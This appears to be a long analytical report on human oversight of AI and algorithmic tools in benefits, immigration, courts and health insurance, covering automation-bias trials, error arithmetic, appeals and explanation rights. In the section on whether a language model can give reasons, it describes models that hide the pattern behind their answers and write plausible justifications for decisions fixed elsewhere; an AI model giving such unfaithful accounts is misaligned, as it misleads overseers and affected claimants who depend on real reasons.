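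The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, which is almost zero. Caseworkers said they followed roughly 70% of the suggestions, and how often they agreed with the chatbot did not vary significantly with its quality. They also rejected a lot of good advice. Caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

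Some of the caseworkers' trust in the chatbot was reasonable. Someone who gets half of such questions right alone should usually follow a chatbot that is right 85% of the time, even though she will then repeat its mistakes. The trial also made checking harder than it would be in an office, because the researchers asked the caseworkers to rely on their own knowledge and not look anything up.

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports another trial, this one with eight adjudicators who decide unemployment benefit claims in Colorado. A language model drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers, such as what had led someone to quit, and the adjudicators could edit them. They alternated weeks with and without the tool and wrote 788 drafts for old claims. Quality reviewers who did not know which drafts had been written with the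 tool showed no clear preference for either kind. The average drafting time differed by only four seconds.

All eight adjudicators nevertheless called the tool useful, and half believed it saved time. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show whether the adjudicators would have caught any. But the trial is a reason to be cautious about officials' accounts of how software affects them, such as Home Office caseworkers' assurances that AI summaries had not influenced their decisions.

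In the Colorado trial, the reviewers also preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote unaided to those the agency had originally sent in the same cases, by 56% to 26%. The participants may have been unusually skilled, or they may have taken more care because they had no backlog and knew they were being studied. If they took more care, experiments like this one will tend to overstate how well officials check software on an ordinary working day.

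### Officials who overrule the software

By contrast, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed studies of risk scores in criminal courts and found no sign that judges rely too much on the scores. Their best evidence is a randomised trial by Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, the first to test such a tool on real judicial decisions. It covered 1,891 cases in which American judges decided whether and on what terms to release someone before trial. The judges received a recommendation from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in only some of the cases.

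Judges who saw the tool's recommendation departed from it 30% of the time. Their false positive and false negative rates for reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it, so there is no evidence that the tool made their decisions better or worse. Their agreement with the tool in the other 70% of cases isn't evidence of deference, because a judge can reach the same conclusion for her own reasons.

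Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the effect of a sentencing tool's recommendations in Virginia shrank over time, although one might expect officials to grow complacent as they get used to a tool. Even laypeople in laboratory studies don't always defer to an algorithm. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants changed their prediction about a defendant in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's.

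Officials who overrule a tool can add errors as well as remove them, though. Victoria Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some made better decisions than the tool recommended. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who faced charges of violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the tool were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which predicts little about misconduct before trial. In Virginia, judges who departed from the recommendations tended to give black offenders longer sentences.

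A fault in a child welfare tool provided a more direct test of whether staff notice mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with those the tool should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

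This evidence is important because staff were making real decisions about families, and nobody had warned them to expect errors. They were less likely to follow a score that differed from what the tool would have shown with the right data, but they may still have followed many such scores. The comparison also can't show that they made the right decision for each child, since a correctly calculated score can be a poor guide too.

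*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, a 2022 paper by the public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction that conflicted with other information and were told it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. In the second, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had recently made them wary of both discrimination and algorithms.

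These experiments count against the idea that officials defer more to machines than to people. But they are compatible with the results from Los Angeles, because people who follow a wrong algorithm no more often than a wrong expert may still follow both too often. It makes little difference to Dana whether her caseworker would have believed a colleague's false summary just as readily.

Kahn and colleagues found that 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. The cadets were asked to identify a target, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. Their training may explain the difference, but they also volunteered for the study and differ from the public in other ways.

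### What could explain the difference

Whether a study finds automation bias may depend partly on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the answers, while all four of the others used experts on work like their own. When experts did show the bias on familiar work, it was much weaker. This fits the results for the judges and the hotline staff. The Los Angeles caseworkers fall in between. They were professionals, but they said only about half of the questions resembled their daily work, and only 4% were very familiar with the material.

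Access to other evidence probably matters more than job title. The hotline staff had the caller's account as well as a score, and a judge has the case file and hears from the lawyers, including a defense lawyer with good reason to object to a harsh recommendation. The Los Angeles caseworkers had only their memory. Even the online workers caught about four in five errors when the right number was in front of them, but they caught far fewer when they had to apply a rule they did not fully understand. People seem to check software fairly well when they have independent evidence and know how to interpret it.

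De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on software when they were short of time or the task was complex, and less when they had to answer to others for a decision. Judges give their decisions in public and the parties can appeal, whereas a benefits caseworker usually works alone and few people read what she writes.

Officials may also be less likely to question a written summary than a score. A judge who sees a score of nine knows that it is an estimate and may have her own opinion of the risk. The sentence "her brother lives with her and earns a wage" looks like a fact taken from the file, so the judge has no obvious reason to form an opinion about it. This is a conjecture, because none of these experiments compared scores with summaries. If it's right, we can learn little about AI summaries from the reassuring studies of judges, nearly all of which concern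 scores.

In most of these respects, Dana's caseworker resembles the people in the more worrying experiments. The transcript gives her independent evidence, but it takes time to read, and nobody is there to argue Dana's side. Her knowledge of the benefit rules should help, but it won't show her that the brother is invented. She would have to check the transcript to find that out.

There is much less research on errors of omission. The Los Angeles and emissions experiments planted only false statements or figures, so they did not test whether people notice that a summary has left something out. Officials may be better or worse at noticing omissions than the published catch rates suggest, and the cockpit studies give some reason to expect worse.

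### The arithmetic of review

Even a careful reviewer lets many errors through if the software makes enough of them. In the Home Office's pilot, specialists rejected 9% of the asylum summaries. If an agency sent 10,000 summaries with the same share of faults straight to caseworkers, 900 would be faulty, and caseworkers who caught half of those would miss the other 450.

The catch rate has two parts, which are how often the caseworker opens the source and how often she notices a fault once she has opened it. If she opens the transcript in 60% of cases, without knowing which summaries are faulty, and then notices 80% of the faults, her catch rate is

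0.6 × 0.8 = 48%,

and 468 faulty summaries remain. Training that raised the 80% to 90% would reduce the number to 414. Enough time to open every transcript would reduce it to 180. An agency that responds to errors by training its staff, without reducing their workload, may therefore be working on the less important part of the problem.

If one reviewer catches half of the faulty summaries and misses 450, a second would probably catch fewer than half of those, leaving more than 225, because the faults the first reviewer missed are likely to be harder to spot. Both reviewers read the same misleading sentence, and a detail plausible enough to fool one may well fool the other. Beck and colleagues cite research on text labelling in which people who started from a machine's suggestions made more systematic errors than people who worked from scratch.

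Reviewers also spoil some correct outputs, as the participants in the emissions study did. If they wrongly change 3% of the 9,100 correct summaries, they add 273 errors to the 450 they missed. The total of 723 is still lower than the original 900. But if the software improves until only 2% of its summaries are faulty, and the reviewers perform as before, they remove 100 of the 200 faults and spoil 294 of the 9,800 correct summaries. That leaves 394 errors, almost twice as many as without any review.

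In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *s*,

where *p* is the share of outputs that are faulty, *c* is the share of faults that reviewers catch, and *s* is the share of correct outputs that they spoil. The 3% is invented. A caseworker who checks a summary against a transcript will rarely replace a true statement with a false one, so *s* should be low for that task. It is likely to be higher when an official replaces a risk score with her own impression.

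However, a better tool can make reviewers worse at checking it. If 9% of summaries are faulty, a caseworker who reads forty a week will see three or four bad ones, which gives her a reason to keep looking. If one in a thousand is faulty, she will see about two a year. After months of finding nothing, she may reasonably decide her time is better spent elsewhere. The remaining faults may also be the hardest to spot, if the developers removed the obvious ones first.

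Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues conclude that greater accuracy makes the bias more likely, which goes a little further than the finding, since the finding is partly about consistency. The newer experiments don't show people adjusting to accuracy. The Los Angeles caseworkers agreed with less accurate chatbots about as often as with more accurate ones, and the participants in the emissions study behaved much the same whether their first three figures had all been right or all wrong. But those tests were short and nobody told the participants which answers were wrong, so they had much less chance to become complacent than an official who uses the same tool for a year.

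Relying on AI can also weaken the skills people need to catch its errors. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians became worse at finding tumours on their own within months of getting AI support. A caseworker who no longer reads full transcripts may similarly lose her sense of what a normal interview contains, and so fail to notice when something is missing.

A more accurate tool can still be the better choice. Suppose one tool is wrong in 10% of 10,000 cases and officials catch 60% of its errors, leaving 400. A tool that is wrong in 5% of cases would leave slightly more, 450, if officials caught only 10% of its errors. But a tool that is wrong in 2% of cases would leave only 200 even if officials caught none. The agency would then make fewer wrong decisions, but it would have no working safeguard if a software update or a new type of case raised the error rate again.

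### The lack of tests in Britain

An agency that relies on human review could measure how many errors its officials catch by adding known errors to a sample of outputs and counting how many they find. British agencies have published almost no such measurements. In July 2026 the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that funds social research, released *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI in administrative, civil and family justice. The review identified 45 tools in use or in development in the UK and found public evaluations for only a small minority.

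Existing evaluations mostly measure how much time staff think they save and how satisfied they are with the outputs, both of which proved misleading in Colorado. Sargeant found no evaluation of a tool deployed in the UK that examined whether human oversight is effective, even though official policy and the guidance for judges treat oversight as the main safeguard. She also found no study of how an AI-assisted process in the British justice system had affected the people whose cases it handled.

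Her review did not cover criminal justice or benefits, but she thinks its findings probably apply there too. On the published evidence, no British agency can say what share of errors its officials catch, though the lack of tests doesn't mean they are failing to catch them.

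## Contestability: whether the person affected can get an error corrected

When officials miss an error, the person it harms may be the only one left who can spot it. The decision is contestable only if she can get it corrected in practice, and for that she generally has to

- know that software contributed to the decision;
- receive the real reasons for it;
- have the evidence that would expose the error;
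- reach someone with the power to change the result; and
- get through the wait without harm that a later correction can't undo.

Some cases need fewer of these. Dana could dispute her brother's wage without ever hearing about a language model, as long as the agency's letter mentioned it. When a case needs all five, small losses add up. If each condition held for 80% of the people wronged, independently of the others, all five would hold for only

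0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

of them. If each held for 60%, the result would be about 8%.

Contestability differs from transparency, because an agency can publish a good description of its software without telling anyone what the software did in their case. It also differs from a formal right of appeal, which Dana has but can't make much use of until she knows what to dispute. She wouldn't need to appeal if a caseworker took her call, opened the transcript and restored the money.

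### Visa applicants who can't see how they were sorted

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort temporary visa applications from abroad into tiers by complexity. The software automatically finds some of the simple ones eligible. Only officers can refuse an application, and they see neither the sorting rules nor the software's analysis of the file. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the department's published assessment of this system with what applicants wrote about their cases on Reddit.

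The department did well on transparency by the usual standards. It answered 65 questions about the system's risks and published a review by Canada's National Research Council. The reviewers praised the choice of a decision tree, a model that people can read as a series of simple questions, but suggested trying more complex models too. The department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. However, only nine of the 65 questions ask for a long answer, and the department disclosed little about which facts determine an application's tier.

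Applicants had to guess how decisions were made. One Reddit user described a friend who declared C$1,500 for a four-hour layover in Canada. An officer refused him a transit visa because his finances were "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel", and the user asked whether the money was not enough. Others wondered whether an American visa would speed up the process, or how much money to show in the bank.

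The posts are evidence of what applicants don't know, but they can't show how often the sorting goes wrong. Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts, but only about 5% came from the groups specifically about temporary visas, and none of the writers could tell whether the software had affected them. An officer refused the man with the layover, so the vague reason for the refusal may have had nothing to do with software.

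The department rates the system's effect on people's rights as little or none, because it only speeds up approvals. That is a fair point about refusals, but someone whose application the system wrongly treats as complex may wait longer. The Reddit users were counting days because of weddings, jobs and births, and users in one thread reported that the official estimate had risen from around 210 days to over 390. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the system sorted them, are rarely told how their file moved through it, and can't find a simple note of it in the records they can see. The department answered that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration, but applicants who are still waiting have no decision to appeal.

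Those who do get to court have to connect the software to a specific mistake. Karas and Asadi describe several challenges to decisions made with Chinook, the department's tool for organising files. In one, the Federal Court rejected the applicant's argument that Chinook had made the officer's assessment unfair, because he had no evidence that the tool had caused the officer to overlook anything. The department holds most of the evidence that could prove such a link, and doesn't always keep it. In a 2024 case, *Mehrara*, the judge warned that systematically deleting the material such tools generate may not be best practice, particularly when that material includes risk indicators.

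The applicants in *Mehrara* won anyway, because the officer had doubted their plans without dealing with their detailed evidence. In *Safarian*, the officer's notes were mostly boilerplate that appeared to come from Chinook, and the court set the refusal aside as illogical without deciding whether software was to blame. So applicants can win without knowing what the software did, if the stated reasons are bad enough. But they have to go to the Federal Court, which is expensive, and the court usually sends the case back for a new decision instead of granting the visa.

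### Recordings deleted after a month

Some British social workers use software that records a meeting, writes it up and deletes the recording within 30 days as standard. In Legal Futures' *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE, a legal charity, warns that some of these tools use a language model to fill gaps where the sound is poor or nobody speaks. This makes the text more readable but also makes invented text more likely.

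Suppose such a tool adds suicidal thoughts to the notes of a visit, as happened to one social worker the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed, and a council relies on the notes when it asks a family court to take a child into care. The mother says she never mentioned suicide. The court could settle the matter by listening to the recording, but the recording will probably be gone by the time she reads the council's evidence. Courts in England and Wales have up to 26 weeks to finish a care case and often take longer. Even if she asks for the recording straight after the visit, the council normally has a month to answer a request for personal data, which is about as long as the recording lasts.

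The judge would then have to choose between a parent with an obvious motive to deny the remark and a professional's notes. Without the recording, a dishonest parent could also claim that an accurate note was made up. Lefley mentions this risk, which gives councils their own reason to keep the audio.

But without deletion, councils would store thousands of hours of families' most private conversations, which someone could leak or use for other purposes. A council could keep only the recordings that might matter in court, but it often can't tell within a month which ones those are. JUSTICE wants judges, social workers, families and regulators to agree on a standard. Police and prosecutors already stress in their joint procedure that they need to keep the original audio when they use AI transcription in criminal cases.

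### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

American patients have more formal rights of appeal than most, so their cases are a good test of how much these rights help. Medicare is the public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. Many of them choose Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer provides the coverage. Gene Lokken, a Medicare Advantage patient, broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at the age of 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

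Lokken's estate and other patients or their families are suing the insurer, UnitedHealth, alleging that it let a program called nH Predict overrule doctors. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. nH Predict estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar earlier patients, so it works more like a risk score than a language model. Optum, the UnitedHealth business that owns the program's developer, naviHealth, has noted that naviHealth is not generative AI, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the program projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. If this is accurate, the employees patients could most easily reach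 had good reason not to help them.

A patient who is refused can appeal to an independent reviewer, ask the same reviewer to reconsider, go before an administrative law judge, and finally ask for a hearing at the Medicare Appeals Council. The patient must normally complete all four steps before suing. The plaintiffs say this was practically impossible, because whenever a patient won an appeal, the company immediately sent a new refusal, and it paid the few claims that got close to the end. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), by Judge John Tunheim, let them sue without finishing the appeals. He reasoned that further appeals would be futile if the allegations were true, and that later payment could not make up for injuries that had worsened because patients went without care. He had to assume at that stage that the allegations were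 true, and no court has yet tested them.

Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal law overrides them. The surviving claims are based on the insurance contract, in which UnitedHealthcare promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A trial would therefore mainly address whether the company broke that promise, and the plaintiffs could win without proving that the program's estimates were wrong.

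This also limits the evidence the patients can get. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment, and how the company's AI review board oversees it. But the company can withhold the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind the program, because the judge did not consider them relevant to the contract claims. Like Eric Loomis, who never learned how COMPAS weighted his answers, the patients can't recalculate their own results.

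The case was still at this stage in the autumn of 2026. In a *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September, the court moved the patients' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose new dates for later steps. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) from May, the patients had until 31 December to ask for a class action. The case was to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than five years after UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for Lokken's care.

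### Delays that nobody can appeal

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely required approval before treatment. In January 2026 it began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. Companies use AI to help screen requests for certain procedures, and a clinician must review a request before the company can refuse it. The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves, which critics see as an incentive to refuse.

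The trial has also caused delays. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, drives two and a half hours every few months for an injection in his spine. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that when he arrived in February, he learned that he now needed approval first. He had to come back about a month later, and the two round trips took ten hours of driving. His clinic then asked him to make a third trip to fill in a form, and he hasn't gone.

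Curry got his injection, so he had no refusal to appeal, and an appeal could not have undone the extra pain he had during the month he waited. His story doesn't show how common such delays are, or that AI caused this one, since he could also have been sent home to wait for a clerk's approval.

### The arithmetic of appeal

Suppose that an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If 10% of them appeal and 80% of those win, the appeals correct

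1,000 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 80

of the errors, or 8%. A perfect tribunal that never turned away a good case would correct only 20 more. But if half of the people appealed to the existing tribunal, it would correct 400. An agency that wants appeals to work should therefore usually worry more about the people who never appeal than about the quality of the hearings.

The numbers are similar for Medicare Advantage, where insurers denied 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, according to Potter. Appeals therefore reversed roughly 310,000 denials, a little under 10% of all denials. KFF, a health research organisation, found much the same rates for 2024, when denials rose to about 4.1 million.

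Critics often treat the success rate of appeals as the error rate of the decisions. They are different because people choose whether to appeal. Take 1,000 denials, of which patients appeal 120 and win 96, or 80%. These results are compatible with two very different situations:

| | Insurer mostly right | Insurer mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 100 | 800 |
| Wrong denials appealed and reversed | 96 | 96 |
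| Correct denials appealed and upheld | 24 | 24 |
| Share of denials that were wrong | 10% | 80% |
| Share of wrong denials corrected | 96% | 12% |

In the first situation, almost everyone with a good case appeals, and the system works well. In the second, people appeal regardless of how good their case is, and most of those wrongly denied never get the error corrected. If we assume only that every appeal is decided correctly, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.6%, if none of the 880 unappealed denials was wrong, to 97.6%, if all of them were.

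The error rate probably lies well inside that range. Doctors are more likely to appeal when they think the insurer has made an obvious mistake, which would make the success rate of appeals higher than the error rate. But very ill or confused patients may be the least able to appeal, however good their case. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first decision was unreasonable, because a doctor may have sent a crucial record only with the appeal. The range also leaves out the requests that insurers approved, about 94% of the total.

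The claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" depends on this confusion. According to the complaint, patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but only about 0.2% appealed. For every 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Those reversals are worrying, but we can infer almost nothing from them about the other 9,980 denials.

More people can see an appeal through when they have help and something to live on. *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration* (Pasquale and Malgieri, 2024) cites figures on about a million Americans who applied for Social Security disability benefits in one year. The agency initially granted 36% of the claims, but 59% eventually succeeded. So about 240,000 people, or 36% of those first refused, later got the benefit. One likely explanation is that lawyers take these cases for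 a share of the back payments, so claimants don't have to pay in advance. Some claimants had also become sicker or found new evidence, so not all of the first refusals were mistakes. Many waited months or years, and the paper cites an estimate that thousands of eventual recipients die before they get a decision.

### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

English law can make the evidence condition harder to meet. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. If a defendant produces evidence of a fault, the prosecution must prove that the computer was reliable. But a defendant may have no way of finding a fault in a system that belongs to the prosecutor.

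From 1999 to 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, most of them after prosecutions by the Post Office itself. The evidence came from Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, which showed money missing from their branches. In many cases, faults in Horizon could have created the shortfall. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked repeatedly for records that might reveal such faults. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal cleared her and 38 others in 2021. Parliament cleared hundreds more with a 2024 law, because the courts would have taken years to hear the cases individually.

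Until 2000, prosecutors had to show that a computer had been operating properly before they could use its records. The Law Commission, which reviews English law, considered this rule impractical, and Parliament abolished it on the commission's advice. Courts then went back to presuming that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, just as the Post Office's Horizon accounting system was spreading to thousands of branches.

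It's hard to say how many convictions the presumption caused. Many defendants pleaded guilty, often after the Post Office offered to drop a more serious charge, so no jury considered the computer evidence in their cases. The Court of Appeal put most of the blame on the Post Office, which had failed to investigate Horizon or to disclose what it knew. The judges also found that the Post Office had in effect made defendants prove that no money was missing. With full disclosure, many defendants could have rebutted the presumption. But the presumption let the Post Office go to court without showing that Horizon was reliable. Having to show that might have forced someone to look at the error logs.

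In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing the rule, and at the start of 2026 ministers were still considering the responses. It is hard to decide which evidence a new rule should cover. If prosecutors had to prove the reliability of every phone that stored a text message, trials would run into the problems that led Parliament to abolish the old rule. The barrister Paul Marshall and several computer scientists have proposed a two-stage compromise. The party relying on a computer system would first disclose the system's known faults, audits and changes, and would have to prove the system reliable only if these gave cause for doubt. Horizon would probably have failed at the first stage if the Post Office had disclosed the records honestly.

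The presumption applies in courts, not benefit agencies. But an agency can put people in much the same position without it, as Australia's benefits agency did when it told Robodebt claimants to disprove their debts.

### When American law requires a hearing

The US Constitution forbids the government to take away a person's benefits without due process of law. How much process is due depends largely on *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1976. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his medical file, and he argued that he should have had a hearing first. The court weighed three factors:

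1. how much the person stands to lose;
2. the risk that the existing procedure leads to a wrong decision, and how much another safeguard would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard.

Eldridge lost because disability benefits didn't depend on financial need, the court trusted the doctors' reports that officials relied on, and hearings for everyone would have been expensive. Six years earlier, the court had required a hearing before a state could end welfare payments, which people depended on to live.

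The test resembles a cost-benefit calculation, although judges don't put numbers in it. If a wrongful cut costs a person *V* while she waits for an appeal, and a safeguard that costs *C* per case reduces the risk of error from *e*₀ to *e*₁, the safeguard is worth having when

*V* × (*e*₀ − *e*₁) > *C*.

Suppose a state's software cuts disabled people's home care, each wrongful cut costs $3,000, and a hearing costs $400. If hearings reduced the error rate from 20% to 5%, they would save $450 per case and be worth holding. If they reduced it from 5% to 2%, they would save only $90. A claimant's argument for a hearing is therefore weaker when the software is usually accurate, even if it got her case wrong.

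The calculation changes when every cut follows from one faulty formula. Separate hearings won't help much then, because each hearing officer will apply the formula again. Disclosing the formula places little burden on the state and could help everyone affected, so the second and third factors both favour disclosure. Idaho, for example, used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities and at first refused to reveal it, calling it a trade secret. After the claimants obtained the formula, they showed that its data were badly flawed, and in 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state had violated due process.

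The justices in *Eldridge* also had to interpret appeal statistics. The two sides calculated reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted. The court said that bare statistics rarely give a satisfactory measure of whether a procedure is fair.

Due process mainly restrains governments, so the patients suing UnitedHealth can't simply apply the three factors to a private insurer. Tunheim cited *Eldridge* for a different test in that judgment, which determines when someone can sue without finishing the official appeals.

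### Rights to an explanation in Europe and Britain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. This seemed to leave out scores, because someone else normally uses them to make the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a person refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the borrower would have had no right to an explanation from the only company that knew how the score was calculated.

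In February 2025 the same court ruled on what such an explanation must contain. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer could demand an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result, which is often what a person needs to find an error. If the company claims its method is a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer can see. That gives her more than Loomis got, but the ruling came over five years after the refusal.

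Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person significantly harmed by a decision can demand a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The article covers decisions based on the output of many systems that the act classes as high-risk, including some used for benefits, policing and immigration, and it can apply even when a human makes the final decision. It was due to apply from August 2026. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems to as late as December 2027. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains those rules but depends on its definition of high-risk, so a postponement could put the article's start date in dispute.

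If Dana lived in Germany, Article 86 might still not help her. The act exempts some tools that only prepare material for a human's assessment, unless they profile people, and the agency could argue that a summary is just preparation. The SCHUFA ruling concerned a calculated probability about a person, so it might not cover a sentence about her brother. Even if she got an explanation, she would still have to appeal, because neither law would require the agency to restore her benefit.

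British law became more permissive in February 2026, when changes made by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. The law used to forbid significant decisions made solely by automated means, unless the person had consented, a contract required the decision or another law authorised it. It now generally allows them if the organisation provides safeguards, but keeps stricter rules for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records.

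Supporters can argue that a ban with exceptions encouraged organisations to add a token human to the process, whereas under the new act human involvement counts only if it is meaningful. That is an improvement on paper, but Dana would struggle to prove that her caseworker's review was not meaningful, because only the agency knows how long it took.

### Can a language model give reasons?

These rights all assume that the reasons a person receives are the real ones. Pasquale and Malgieri consider an agency that scores claims by how closely their wording resembles that of successful past claims. The calculation might be too complex for anyone to explain, so the agency could ask a language model to write the reasons.

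They object to more than fabricated facts. Even if every sentence were true, the model would have written the text to fit a result the score had already determined. A claimant who disproved the stated reason would leave the real one unchallenged. They also argue that writing reasons can improve a decision. A judge may discover while drafting that the statute doesn't support her snap judgment, but she is less likely to do so if software instantly supplies arguments for it.

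They conclude that automation should never deny benefits to anyone whose claim is minimally plausible. They would let software grant a small share of urgent claims without written reasons, because someone who gets the money quickly has little need for an explanation.

The best reply starts from the fact that human reasons are often no better. The American law professor Eugene Volokh has proposed judging an AI's legal opinions by their quality, not by how it produced them. He argues that courts could legitimately use these opinions if experts can't tell them from those of capable judges. Judges already sign opinions that their clerks drafted. People also misreport their own motives. In one experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but said they chose it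 for its quality. Language models do something similar. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always the first option. The models then favoured the first option in new questions, but hardly ever mentioned the pattern when explaining their answers.

On this view, how a reason was produced matters less than whether the agency has to stand by it. If the agency refuses a claim on a stated ground and a tribunal finds that ground false, the refusal should be overturned, whether a person or a machine wrote the letter. In *Safarian*, bad reasons were enough for the Canadian court to set aside the refusal.

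Pasquale and Malgieri also describe language models as mere next-word predictors that can't apply law to facts. That description is much harder to defend for the models of late 2026 than it was in 2024. But their main argument doesn't depend on it, because even a brilliant lawyer can't give the real reasons for a score she doesn't understand.

A tribunal can reject reasons that are false or illogical, but a good model will rarely give such reasons. It can write a sound justification for almost any decision, including a wrong one, and if the claimant refutes it, the model can write another. A caseworker could do this too, but it would take her much longer, and she might notice that she was defending a mistake.

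A stated reason is real if disproving it would remove the basis for the decision. Suppose Dana's caseworker cuts her award because of her brother's wage and has a language model write the letter. If Dana proves that he lives elsewhere, the caseworker has no grounds left and should restore the money, so the letter gave the real reason even though a model wrote it. But if the award was cut because of a score, and the model's output cited the brother only as a plausible justification, proving that he lives elsewhere would change nothing. Volokh's approach is adequate for the first situation, and Pasquale and Malgieri are right about the second, but Dana can't tell from the letter which one she is in.

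## Whether machine errors differ from human errors

Suppose the invented wage takes Dana over the income limit and the agency refuses to help with her rent. It also refuses Leila, who also lives alone with her child. Leila said in her interview that her brother used to live with her and pay half the bills, but the clerk who read the transcript missed the words "used to". Both refusals rest on the same false claim, that a brother with a wage lives in the home, and both women are short of the same amount when the rent is due.

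If all that matters is the effect on the person, a wrong decision is equally bad whether a machine or a human made it. But an agency also has to decide how to process its next 10,000 claims, and that choice could depend on how often each type of error happens, what kind of mistake it is, whether it affects other claimants, how easy it is to detect, and whether anyone can be held accountable for it.

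### How often people get it wrong

Some of the best evidence for defenders of software concerns how often people make errors. American immigration judges all apply the same national asylum law, but their grant rates vary enormously. According to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), over about six years one judge in San Francisco granted asylum in 97.1% of cases and another in the same court in 4.8%. In New York the rates ranged from 2.6% to 92.4%.

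We can turn such a gap into a minimum error rate without knowing which claims deserved to succeed. Suppose that the two San Francisco judges had heard identical cases, and that a share *g* of those cases deserved asylum. The generous judge must have been wrong in at least 97.1% − *g* of them and the strict judge in at least *g* − 4.8%. Their error rates therefore add up to at least

(97.1% − *g*) + (*g* − 4.8%) = 92.3%,

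or about 46% each on average. They would have done almost as well by tossing a coin.

The judges did not hear identical cases. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) notes that a judge's rate also depends on applicants' nationalities, whether they have lawyers, whether they are in detention, and current policy. In 2008, GAO, the audit office of Congress, adjusted for differences between cases and still found large gaps. In 14 of 19 courts, people who had come forward to apply were at least four times as likely to win with the most generous judge as with the strictest. These comparisons use the most extreme judges in each court, so 46% is not an estimate for a typical judge. But they show that many people won or lost because of who heard their case.

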